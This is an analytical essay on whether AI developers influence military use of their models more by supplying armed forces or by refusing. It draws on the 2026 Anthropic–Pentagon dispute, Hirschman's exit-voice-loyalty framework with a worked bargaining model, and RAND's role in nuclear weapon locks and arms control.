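# Influence over military AI: does supplying armed forces change what they do, or does refusing?

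## What AI labs sell to militaries, and what counts as influence

Armed forces buy artificial intelligence (AI) from the same companies that sell it to the public. The most contested purchases are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems available. These models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, read and write text, analyse data and write software. Some developers hold that supplying a military gives them influence over how it uses AI. Critics answer that this influence is mostly illusory, and that a company with objections would achieve more by refusing to sell.

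In 2026 this disagreement became a public fight in the United States. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, renamed the Department of War in 2025) use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which is a formal finding that its product endangers national security systems. That designation shuts Anthropic out of defense work. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the ban (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed agreements with the Pentagon.

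Here, participation means supplying, advising or investing in a military while trying to change how it acts. Abstention means declining to supply a military, either entirely or for a particular use. A company can do both at once, as Anthropic did when it sold Claude for nearly all military uses but refused two.

### How a model reaches a military user

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that defense and intelligence agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Much of this is desk work. An analyst might ask for a summary of a thousand reports, or a planner might ask for the weak points in a supply route. Some of it is much closer to the use of force. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, cites a Washington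 Post report that Claude was proposing targets in the American campaign against Iran.

A developer can sell directly to the government, which lets it negotiate the terms and try to write its own limits into the deal. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million.

Militaries can also use a model through the cloud. The model stays on servers in a data centre, and military users send it requests over a secure network. Either the developer or the cloud company that hosts the model may hold the contract. OpenAI explained in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it accepted only cloud deployment for its classified work. This keeps its models off "edge" devices, the computers aboard drones and vehicles, where the company could not see how they were used.

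The remaining route is through an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into its own system. Palantir is the main example. Its Maven Smart System merges data feeds and intelligence for commanders and speeds up target selection, and it is one of the ways Claude reached classified networks. A senior Pentagon official quoted in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran campaign, or roughly 340 a day. He was crediting Maven as a whole, so outsiders cannot attribute a share of those strikes to any one model inside it.

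The route determines who can enforce a limit. When a developer supplies a model through an integrator, its rights may depend on a private commercial agreement between the two. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out that the developer's deal with the government may then not settle how soldiers use the model. The same problem arises in Britain, where, according to Rosen in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Palantir is also the main channel through which Claude reaches the Ministry of Defence.

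### The rules around a model

A developer can limit how customers use its model in two ways: a usage policy and a safety stack. The usage policy is a written set of rules on what customers may do with the model. The safety stack is the set of technical controls, which includes training the model to refuse some requests, classifiers (programs that screen inputs and outputs), and monitoring. Enforcing the policy depends on somebody noticing a breach and having the right to act on it, while the safety stack can block a request as it arrives, for as long as the developer controls the software.

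In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to remove such limits by telling the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into its AI contracts within 180 days. The clause would let the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the supplier's own rules forbid. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which Tillipman reads as covering technical safeguards as well as contract wording.

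A supplier's options when it thinks the government has broken a promise depend on the type of contract. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier in a dispute typically has to keep working and claim compensation, usually money, afterwards. Many of the AI deals appear to be other transaction agreements, which fall outside the standard procurement rules and carry only the remedies the parties negotiated. A developer that did not negotiate a right to suspend service may not have one.

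The Pentagon also has its own policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), allows weapons that fire without a human's approval, but requires designers to build them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not fix what level is appropriate. Autonomous weapons need realistic testing, plus approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Several categories are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and human-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attack.

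The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or any system that is not itself a weapon. Software that suggests targets to an officer therefore probably falls outside it, even though its suggestions may lead to a strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating a kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system, which would need a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees a more basic gap, since no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Because the directive is internal policy and not statute, as Rosen notes, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

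### Four things a supplier might change

A company that claims influence over a military could have any of four things in mind, and they are not equally hard to get.

Contract terms are the easiest form of influence for a supplier to secure. The parties can change them in days, and the supplier can announce the change the same evening. Technical safeguards are harder to secure because the customer has to accept a model that sometimes refuses an officer's instructions. But unlike contract terms, safeguards act on each request.

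Military doctrine and policy cover the armed forces' own rules and habits, such as Directive 3000.09, how operators are trained, and who approves a strike. A change at this level would apply to every supplier's product and could remain in place after the company that argued for it left. Suppliers also have the least standing at this level. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

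Norms are what other firms and states come to treat as normal. OpenAI was trying to set a norm when it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. Norms can also spread in the opposite direction. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that would extend the "any lawful" requirement to civilian purchases.

A supplier can succeed on one of these and fail on another within a few weeks. OpenAI's contract of February 2026 cites Directive 3000.09 as a safeguard. A few days later Human Rights Watch, in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), wrote that Hegseth's January memo had "apparently" removed the human-judgment requirement on which that safeguard rests. In June President Trump ordered an update of the directive, which suggests it was still in force. Still, OpenAI had tied its limit to a document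 that its customer was free to change. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. Without the full text, outsiders cannot check how well that works.

### Three tests of influence

Announcements are poor evidence, so each claim of influence has to pass three tests.

1. Did practice change? Practice means what analysts, planners and commanders do, or what the software allows them to do.
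2. Can anyone trace the change to the supplier, adviser or investor, and not to Congress, public anger, a new administration or the military's own interests?
3. Did the change last?

Anthropic's early contracts show that a supplier can limit how armed forces use its models without demonstrably changing what they do. The contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons among the permitted uses. In February 2026 Amodei wrote that, to the company's knowledge, these exceptions had not been a barrier to the adoption and use of its models in the armed forces. He meant this as reassurance, but it also means that he could point to no operation that had gone differently because of them. The limits may have discouraged some officials from asking for these uses, but showing that would take a record of a dropped or refused request, and none is public.

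It is even harder to trace what caused a change. In March 2026 OpenAI added wording on domestic surveillance to its Pentagon agreement. OpenAI presented the wording as reflecting a commitment the two parties already shared. Tillipman attributes it to public backlash: hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and a user boycott had helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. If Tillipman is right, part of the credit for the supplier's new wording belongs to people who were threatening to leave.

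The coming revision of Directive 3000.09 will raise the same difficulty. Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026 to issue it. That month the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own provisions, which stress human judgment but largely endorse lethal autonomous weapons (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). If the revised directive has stronger language on human judgment, senators and AI companies will both have grounds to claim credit for it.

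As for lasting, the administration accepted Anthropic's usage restrictions in July 2025. It adopted a policy incompatible with them about six months later.

The evidence on all three tests is thin for two reasons, the first of which is secrecy. The government has not published the contracts in full, the models run on classified networks, and most of what outsiders know comes from companies and officials with a position to defend. OpenAI did not disclose what type of contract it had signed, and Tillipman observes that without this information, nobody can tell whether its red lines (the uses a supplier says it will not allow under any contract) are enforceable.

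The other difficulty is the lack of a counterfactual. The Pentagon either had a given supplier in a given year or it did not, so researchers can only infer whether it would have behaved worse without that company. Older cases help a little, because archives have opened and participants have written memoirs, but they involve different technologies and different kinds of supplier.

### The case for supplying and the case for refusing

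OpenAI has made one of the most detailed public arguments for participation. It argues that the American military needs strong models because adversaries are putting AI into their own armed forces. It also argues that a developer that takes part can keep its safety systems running, decline to supply a version without safeguards, and place security-cleared engineers close enough to see what users do. Such a developer also gets a chance to be heard, since the Pentagon plans a working group with the leading labs and cloud providers. The argument depends on what other companies would do if OpenAI refused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would tell the government "We'll do whatever you want." If he is right, the military loses a scrupulous company's safeguards when that company leaves, and little else changes.

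Tillipman, who is critical of the deal, concedes an important part of this argument. Technical controls may stop a forbidden use as it happens, while a contract dispute would end months or years later. But the controls depend on the customer's willingness to tolerate them. Altman told the same staff meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". The government had already lost patience with Anthropic. In court in May, the government's lawyer cited a "very real prospect of new red lines" as a reason to distrust the company, as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

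*Frontier AI, Anthropic, and the Limits of Vendor Power in War*, an essay by the pseudonymous commentator amuse on X, compares Anthropic to a tank manufacturer that wants to choose where the army drives its tanks. The commentator, who supports the Pentagon, says that a company that cannot accept every lawful use should not bid and that "the honorable path is abstention." The essay is a weak source of fact, and it addresses who has the right to decide but leaves open whether refusing would change anything.

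A stronger case for abstention rests on what happens to a supplier after it signs. Tillipman and Rosen provide most of the premises, though both look to public institutions for the remedy and neither calls for a boycott. The government decides what is lawful and acts on that before anyone can object. Integrators stand between the developer and the user. Once the military depends on the product, the supplier can no longer leave. The Washington Post reported that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

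Trump has since made part of this official policy. His June memorandum bars vendors from disabling deployed models without approval, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). It also directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's advice to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). On this reasoning, a company has the most power before it signs, and refusal is the only limit the customer cannot reinterpret. Even this may overstate the company's power. According to Amodei, officials also threatened to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defense.

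Much of the disagreement is about leverage, the ability to change another party's conduct because it would lose something if you left. The events of early 2026 are mixed evidence of whether labs have it. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of Hegseth's move against Anthropic, so another willing lab was easy to find. Yet Hegseth gave the department six months to move off Anthropic's products, which suggests that replacing a model inside working systems is slow and costly. The government is trying to shorten that delay. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (White House, 2026) describes an order for the rapid onboarding of the most advanced models from multiple vendors. The better that works, the less any one lab's departure will disrupt the Pentagon, and the less reason the Pentagon will have to listen to a lab that stays.

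## Hirschman's exit, voice and loyalty applied to military suppliers

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman gave a general account of when leaving an organisation changes it and when complaining does. The book deals mostly with customers and members, but its argument also applies to suppliers with some adjustments.

Hirschman starts with an organisation whose performance is getting worse. Customers can stop buying and members can leave, which he calls exit. They can also complain to management or to some other authority, which he calls voice. Managers learn from either response that something is wrong. When people exit, managers see sales or membership fall but have to guess why. People who complain give their reasons, but complaining takes effort, and managers can ignore it.

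Hirschman had seen both exit and voice fail in Nigeria, where the state railway went on performing badly even though trucks were competing for its freight. He argued that the shippers who cared most about service, and who would have complained loudest, were the first to move to trucks. Their departure did not worry the managers, because the treasury covered the railway's losses. He thought state schools could decline in the same way when the most demanding parents moved their children to private ones.

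Like the Nigerian railway Hirschman described, a defense ministry does not depend on sales for its income. The suppliers most likely to leave over how a military behaves are also the ones most likely to object while they are there. If they leave and others can do the work, officials may face fewer objections.

Hirschman thought that exit could strengthen voice as well as weaken it. The option to leave makes people less willing to complain, but it makes managers take complaints more seriously. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) applies his framework to Reddit users. It gives boycotts, in which people leave and say what would bring them back, as an example of exit and voice strengthening each other.

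Loyalty is an attachment that, in Hirschman's words, "holds exit at bay and activates voice" (quoted in *Effective Voice*, a 2020 paper on online communities). A loyal member stays longer than the quality of the organisation warrants and uses the time to argue for improvements. This can rescue an organisation that would otherwise lose its best critics at the first disappointment. But it works only if the member might eventually leave, because managers have little to fear from someone who never will.

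### The tamed dissenter

Hirschman was struck by how few American officials resigned in protest over the Vietnam War, although several opposed it in private. He drew on *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), in which James Thomson described what he had seen as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House between 1961 and 1966.

Thomson called the process the "domestication of dissenters." When George Ball, the undersecretary of state, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. They asked him to argue his view at each stage of the escalation, which continued while Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right and the others could feel that they had heard the case against the war. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Thomson's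 superior called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admits that he enjoyed it.

Hirschman added that the licensed dissenter loses power because everyone knows what he will say and can discount it in advance. He has also given up his strongest source of influence, the threat to resign and say why.

Thomson thought officials stayed partly because of what he called the "effectiveness" trap. An official's standing depends on a reputation for being effective, and he can lose it by objecting too often. So he gives way on this issue to be heard on the next one. If he resigned, he would lose even his marginal chance of preventing something bad. Unlike British ministers, American officials also had no seat in parliament to go back to. Meanwhile, the government used its doubters to calm the public. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had more than ten years' experience of Indochina, spent about three-quarters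 of his time answering critics' letters and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics.

This is one participant's testimony, and Thomson himself acknowledged that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier.

A company that advises a military can end up in a similar position. The Pentagon's planned working group would give the leading AI labs a regular hearing. According to *Effective Voice*, Hirschman mostly had in mind voice as the expression of feeling, in settings where complainers have no mechanism for getting results. A lab that can block a deployment or suspend service has such a mechanism, but one that is only consulted may be in George Ball's position, and the military can also cite its presence to reassure critics.

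### Public evils

Leaving is simplest when it ends your involvement. Someone who switches toothpaste brands no longer has to care how the old one tastes. Hirschman pointed out that public goods still affect people who stop taking part in them. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated in state schools. He applied the same reasoning to "public evils", harms that nobody can escape by leaving the organisation that causes them. One example is a reckless foreign policy, because an official who resigns over a war still lives with its consequences.

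It can be reasonable to stay in a worsening organisation if it would do more harm without you. But Hirschman saw that the worse the organisation behaves, the stronger the case for staying to prevent something worse still, so a person who reasons this way never reaches the point of leaving. He suspected that people often used the argument to excuse opportunism. He thought the natural course for someone who does leave is to do so in protest and fight the policy from outside.

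Much of the case for supplying militaries is that bad behaviour by the customer gives a careful lab a reason to stay, if the lab believes a careless one would take its place. One way to guard against this reasoning is for the company to decide in advance what would make it leave, for example by setting a red line and keeping to it.

A supplier also differs from Hirschman's worried member, whose presence improves the organisation and whose exit therefore makes its output worse. A supplier of targeting software adds to what a military can do, for good or ill. If it leaves, the military might lose a safeguard, or it might become less able to do what the supplier objects to. The result depends on who replaces the supplier and what the replacement provides.

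### The game

Hirschman set out his framework in prose and never stated exactly when voice succeeds. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned it into a game-theoretic model of a citizen and a government. Hirschman imagined decline as an accident that managers would want to repair, but in the model the government has harmed the citizen on purpose, for instance by raising a tax. The model also redefines loyalty, which Hirschman used to mean attachment, as accepting the loss and carrying on as before.

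The government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen. The citizen can leave, stay silent or complain. If she complains, the government either gives the benefit back or ignores her, and if it ignores her she decides whether to leave or stay. Three other quantities fix the payoffs:

- E is what the citizen gets by leaving, measured against staying and accepting the loss, which counts as 0.
- c is the cost of complaining, and it is always above 0.
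- L is what the government gains from keeping the citizen, and it is also above 0.

| Outcome | Citizen's payoff | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen leaves at once | E | 1 |
| Citizen stays silent | 0 | 1 + L |
| Citizen complains, government yields | 1 − c | L |
| Citizen complains, is ignored, leaves | E − c | 1 |
| Citizen complains, is ignored, stays | −c | 1 + L |

Solving the game means working backwards from the last decision. If the government has ignored a complaint, the citizen has already lost c. She gets E − c if she leaves and −c if she stays, so she leaves only if E is above 0.

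The government can foresee this. If E is 0 or less, she will stay whatever it does. Ignoring her then gives it 1 + L, while yielding gives it L, so it always ignores her. If E is above 0, she will leave if ignored, and the government will keep the benefit, worth 1, but lose L. It therefore yields only if L is greater than 1.

Together these give the main result, that the government yields to voice only if the citizen can leave (E > 0) and the government values keeping her more than it values what it took (L > 1).

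The citizen's first move depends on whether a complaint would succeed. If it would fail, she either leaves at once or stays silent, because complaining would only leave her worse off. If it would succeed, she complains only if E is no greater than 1 − c, because otherwise she does better by leaving.

### Three suppliers

In this illustration, which is not from Clark, Golder and Golder, a supplier takes the citizen's place and a military buyer takes the government's. The disputed benefit, worth 1, might be a contractual limit on surveillance that the buyer has just removed. E is the value to the supplier of ending the contract, compared with working under the new terms. It can include the supplier's principles and reputation as well as money. L is the value to the buyer of keeping this supplier rather than switching to the next best one. The numbers below are invented, and complaining lowers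 the supplier's payoff by 0.2 in each case.

| Supplier | E | L | Buyer gets by yielding | Buyer gets by ignoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to replace, can afford to leave | 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Supplier complains, buyer restores the limit |
| Easy to replace, can afford to leave | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | Supplier leaves without complaining |
| Hard to replace, punished for leaving | −0.5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Supplier stays and says nothing |

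In the top row, a buyer that ignores the complaint loses the supplier and gets 1. It would get 3 by giving way, so it gives way. The supplier then gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, more than the 0.4 it would get by leaving.

The supplier in the middle row is just as willing to leave, but the buyer values the disputed use (1) more than keeping the supplier (0.3). If the supplier complained before leaving, it would get 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so it leaves immediately and gets 0.4. Its departure doesn't change what the buyer does.

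The bottom row starts with the same supplier as the top one, but the buyer now attaches a penalty of 0.9 to leaving, which takes E from 0.4 to −0.5. If the buyer ignored a complaint, the supplier would get −0.7 by leaving and −0.2 by staying, so it would stay. The buyer knows this and would ignore any complaint, so the supplier doesn't complain and accepts a payoff of 0. The buyer gets 4, more than in either of the other cases. It depends on the supplier as heavily as before, but the supplier can no longer use that dependence. Any penalty of 0.4 or more would have had the same effect.

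Observers of the Anthropic dispute described all of these conditions. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic* noted that Claude had until recently been the only large language model authorised for classified projects, which suggests a high L. Anthropic also expected about $18 billion of revenue in 2026 and could easily walk away from a $200 million contract, which suggests that E was above zero. But the newsletter also noted that the Pentagon had leverage of its own, because it could penalise Anthropic for leaving by designating it a supply chain risk. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) disputed the high L, pointing out that the department had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, whose parameters are public and which no company can withdraw. How much these models lower L depends on how well they do the same work as Claude.

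AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* lists three threats Hegseth made, each with a different effect in the game. Cancelling the contract only brings about the exit the supplier was already threatening. A supply chain risk designation lowers E, the supplier's payoff from exit, because the company can lose other business as well. Compulsion under the Defense Production Act would remove the option of leaving.

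Anthropic refused anyway, and the Pentagon did not yield. This outcome fits the game if leaving was still worth more to Anthropic than accepting the new terms, and if Anthropic overestimated how much the Pentagon needed it. Clark, Golder and Golder find that a citizen who does not know the government's L may complain and be ignored in this way. But outsiders cannot measure E or L, so an analyst can choose values after the event to fit almost any outcome. The game is more useful for working out what must be true for a supplier to have leverage than for predicting who will win.

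Thomson's memoir gives an older example, in which the United States was the supplier. In the autumn of 1963, he and some colleagues at the State Department hoped that American economic and military aid would at last give Washington leverage over Ngo Dinh Diem, South Vietnam's president. He later classed this hope as wishful thinking. Diem's government needed the aid, but Washington had tied its own prestige to South Vietnam and could not easily threaten to leave, which probably weakened its leverage.

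### Power that leaves no record

Clark, Golder and Golder also ask why a government would take a benefit from a citizen if it knew it would have to give it back. They add an earlier move in which the government decides whether to take the benefit, and they include the trouble that a complaint causes the government. If L is greater than 1 and the citizen can credibly leave, the government does not take the benefit, so she keeps it without having to complain. One of their examples is Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 per cent of the country's stock market. Swedish governments kept taxes on invested capital low because the family could have moved its money abroad.

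Supplier influence is hard to study because a company with real leverage may never quarrel publicly with a military, since officials avoid proposing what they know it would refuse. The disputes that reach the newspapers come disproportionately from cases where the supplier was weak or one side misjudged the other. Researchers who look only at public disputes will therefore tend to underestimate what suppliers can do.

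Silence is still poor evidence of influence, since powerless suppliers are silent too. East Germans appeared loyal for decades because they had no way out. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989, they could leave, and many of those who stayed began to protest. A company that has never objected to a military's conduct might have nothing to object to, or might have concluded that objecting was useless.

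Bluffing can also help, because a government that cannot tell whether a citizen would leave may make concessions to one who would stay. Clark, Golder and Golder conclude that citizens without a credible exit should avoid revealing that they lack one. By the same logic, a lab that announces it will always serve the armed forces loses some bargaining power, even if the announcement is sincere.

A supplier may also have such a good exit option that it doesn't use voice. With c at 0.2, a company whose exit is worth 0.9 will leave without complaining, even if the buyer would have yielded, because a successful complaint is worth only 0.8. Clark, Golder and Golder describe the same behavior in wealthy parents who could have forced a state school to improve but pay for a private one instead. A lab with a large civilian business could likewise drop a small defense contract without pressing for a change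 it could have won.

### What the game leaves out

The government in the game can yield to a complaint or ignore it, but it cannot end the relationship. A military can cancel a contract because a supplier complained, which makes speaking up riskier for any company that wants to stay. A country's classified defense work also usually has only one buyer. Hirschman's unhappy customer can go to another shop, but a company that leaves the Pentagon gives up most of the US market for such work.

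The game also leaves out firms that never supplied the military, because it begins with the citizen already inside. Such a firm has nothing to withdraw, and officials will not miss a product they never used. But it keeps its independence and can bargain over the terms of entry before the buyer has any hold on it. Whether that is worth more than an established supplier's threat to leave depends on how much the buyer wants the product and how many other firms offer it.

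Clark, Golder and Golder set aside the problem of getting a group to act together, which matters a great deal when several companies sell similar things. Suppose a buyer could easily replace any one of three labs, losing only 0.3 units of value, but would lose 3 units if all three left. If all three refused the same use, the buyer would have reason to yield. But each lab could win the others' business by staying when they leave, so an agreement to refuse together would be hard to keep. Shareholders who try to pressure a company together have a similar problem.

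The payoffs also cover only the two parties, leaving out civilians in a war zone and people under surveillance, who may have the most at stake. Clark, Golder and Golder note that a government giving way is not inherently good, since the citizen may be defending an unfair privilege. A supplier's influence may likewise benefit no one else. A defense company with high L and positive E could use its leverage to get higher prices or weaker oversight.

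### Critics of Hirschman and of the game

Political scientists admire Hirschman's ideas but have found them hard to test. Dowding and colleagues (2000), in *Exit, voice and loyalty*, reviewed three decades of work and called the results "somewhat disappointing." They argued that exit, voice and loyalty each cover several things that researchers need to separate. Brian Barry had complained in 1974 that loyalty was an "ad hoc equation-filler" which could explain almost any outcome. He also pointed out that people make two decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak. A company can therefore leave with or without complaining, and if it leaves quietly, the buyer may learn nothing about what it did wrong.

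In East Germany in 1989, emigration and protest grew together, which was a problem for Hirschman's claim that exit weakens voice. He acknowledged this in a 1993 article.

The most direct challenge to the game is *Taking Voice Seriously*, which argues that its designers lost what Hirschman valued about voice. He had wanted to persuade economists that speaking up was a real alternative to leaving, and he argued further for this in a follow-up paper also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1974). In the game, voice is only a threat. *Taking Voice Seriously* objects that this is because the game assumes that whatever one side gains the other loses and, in its basic version, that both sides know everything relevant. Without these assumptions, a complaint can work by telling the government something it wants to know. For example, even a ruler who only wants revenue needs to hear that a tax is about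 to ruin the farmers who pay it.

This objection matters a good deal for military suppliers and advisers. An engineer who reports that a model misidentifies vehicles in bad weather does not need to threaten anything, because commanders also want weapons that hit the right target. Scientific advisers such as JASON, a group of academics who worked on Vietnam for the Pentagon, had little to withdraw except their advice. The condition that E > 0 and L > 1 applies best when the buyer understands the supplier's or adviser's objection and wants the disputed use anyway. Amodei's two red lines differ in this respect. When he warns that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, he gives the military information it could use, but when he refuses to assist mass surveillance, he asks the government to give something up.

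*Taking Voice Seriously* also argues that people who cannot leave can become powerful, because they have a strong incentive to organise. On this account, governments respond least when leaving is moderately difficult, because critics can leave too easily to need to organise, but not easily enough for the threat of leaving to worry the government. The argument assumes large numbers of people and a government that watches for unrest, so it applies better to AI companies' employees or the voting public than to a handful of AI companies.

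Even information helps only if somebody acts on it. Public Books' *Listen Closely*, a retrospective published fifty years after *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, observes that Hirschman assumed governments and firms would heed what they heard. Thomson had watched officials politely and repeatedly hear George Ball out, then send more troops.

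## RAND strategists and the beginnings of nuclear arms control

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, advised the US Air Force on nuclear weapons throughout the 1950s. Several of its analysts looked for ways to make nuclear war less likely, and some of their proposals became American practice and later part of a treaty. Analysts from the same circle also worked on how to fight a nuclear war and how to bomb North Vietnam.

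### Who paid for RAND

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, wanted to keep scientists working for the air force in peacetime. The result was RAND, which American Heritage's *The Birth of the RAND Corporation* calls the first think tank and the model for the rest. The Air Force funded it, and Douglas Aircraft, one of the Air Force's big suppliers, housed it. *The Schelling Question*, in the libertarian Mises Wire, adds that Arnold's son had married into the Douglas family. RAND left Douglas in 1948 and became a non-profit corporation, but the Air Force kept paying for most of its work.

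The Air Force gave RAND a lot of freedom for a contractor. Analysts held security clearances, visited bases, questioned officers and could often rewrite the questions the Air Force gave them. They presented their conclusions in briefings, sometimes dozens on a single study. But they had no authority, and RAND could hardly threaten to leave its one main customer, so it had what Hirschman called voice but almost no exit.

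### Locks and the two-person rule

Early atomic bombs were hard to set off by accident because crews kept the nuclear core apart from the explosives until they needed it. In 1957 the United States began to deploy sealed weapons, which always contained everything needed for a detonation. At about this time Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, was studying what could happen if a crew made a mistake or one disturbed airman decided to start a war. In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, Iklé (1958) proposed locks on the weapons themselves and more environmental sensors, which keep a warhead from firing until it has been through something like the acceleration of a launch.

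Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) quotes Iklé as later recalling that he recommended coded locks and two people in charge of critical controls, and that RAND sent him to brief the Pentagon. By his account, General Curtis LeMay heard about it and had every recommendation carried out.

The dates don't fit this account well. If LeMay had installed coded locks in the late 1950s, President Kennedy would not have needed to order them in 1962. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes Air Force officers working on the same dangers before Iklé's report came out, along with engineers at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. In January 1958 an Air Force safety group warned that anyone who knew a certain warhead's circuits could detonate it with some equipment and a little time. The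 Sandia engineer Bob Peurifoy responded by adding a switch that sensed the missile's flight, a measure Iklé would recommend nine months later. Stevens traces the two-person rule to a member of the safety group, Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, who argued that hardware alone could never make the weapons safe enough.

The coded lock began as a solution for nuclear demolition charges, which did not fly and so gave a sensor nothing to detect. By 1960 a Sandia engineer, Don Wilkes, had invented a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of pulses. His colleagues described it to Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory. That December Agnew went to Europe with Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Its members were worried about how loosely the United States controlled the weapons it had assigned to allied forces, and Agnew realised that Wilkes's switch could help.

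Kennedy's advisers took up the idea, but many officers disliked it because a locked weapon takes longer to use. Three official committees studied the question in 1961, and some of the studies recommended no hardware. The armed services insisted on changing the name from "prescribed action link" to the milder "permissive action link". Kennedy approved the locks in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). His order covered all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them, but not the long-range bombers and missiles based in the United States.

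Iklé and Stevens each credit their own institution. Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* says Iklé may have had the idea first but did not advance it, which contradicts his memory of briefing the Pentagon. His claim to the two-person rule is stronger. The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* dates the rule to the late 1950s, when he was recommending it. However, the National Security Archive (2022) describes a Sandia report that still recommended such a rule in October 1961, so the armed services had probably not applied it everywhere by then.

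Iklé probably helped to draw attention to a danger that others were also discovering. Getting the locks adopted required a working switch, a worried congressional committee and a president willing to overrule the objections. Stevens notes that many think tanks did good conceptual work in those years and many contractors built what the government ordered, but few organisations connected the two. American forces still use coded locks and two-person rules.

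### Making surprise attack less attractive

RAND has a better claim to the ideas behind nuclear arms control. In 1951 the Air Force asked it for advice on overseas bomber bases. Albert Wohlstetter, a logician by training, asked instead how many bombers would survive if the Soviet Union struck those bases first. His team concluded in 1954 that very few would, and recommended basing the bombers in the United States and using foreign airfields mainly for refuelling. The Air Force adopted much of this advice, although it also had its own reasons for relying less on foreign bases.

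Wohlstetter (1958) generalized the finding in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, arguing that a large arsenal deters nobody if the enemy can destroy it on the ground, so deterrence depends on how much of it would survive a first strike.

Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who spent a year at RAND, worked out what this meant when both sides were afraid. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader would lose 100 if the enemy struck first. If he strikes first, he loses only S, the damage that the enemy's surviving weapons can do. If he thinks the chance of an enemy attack is p, he expects to lose 100p by waiting and S by striking, so striking looks better once p is greater than S/100.

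If both sides' bombers sit in the open, S might be only 10, and a suspicion of just over 10 per cent is enough to make striking look better. Each leader knows that the other is making the same calculation, which makes both more suspicious. If both sides protect their weapons, S might rise to 80, and a false alarm is much less likely to start a war. Each country is therefore safer when its enemy's weapons can survive an attack. This was an unusual argument to make to an air force, but Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, told *Air Force Magazine*'s readers in 1960 that forces able to survive were the best protection against accidents, false alarms and pre-emptive attacks.

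Wohlstetter was among the experts from ten countries who met in Geneva in November 1958 for the first attempt to negotiate on surprise attack. The Western delegates wanted to discuss inspection technology, while the Soviet side wanted troop reductions and other political measures in Europe. The talks ended after six weeks without an agreement.

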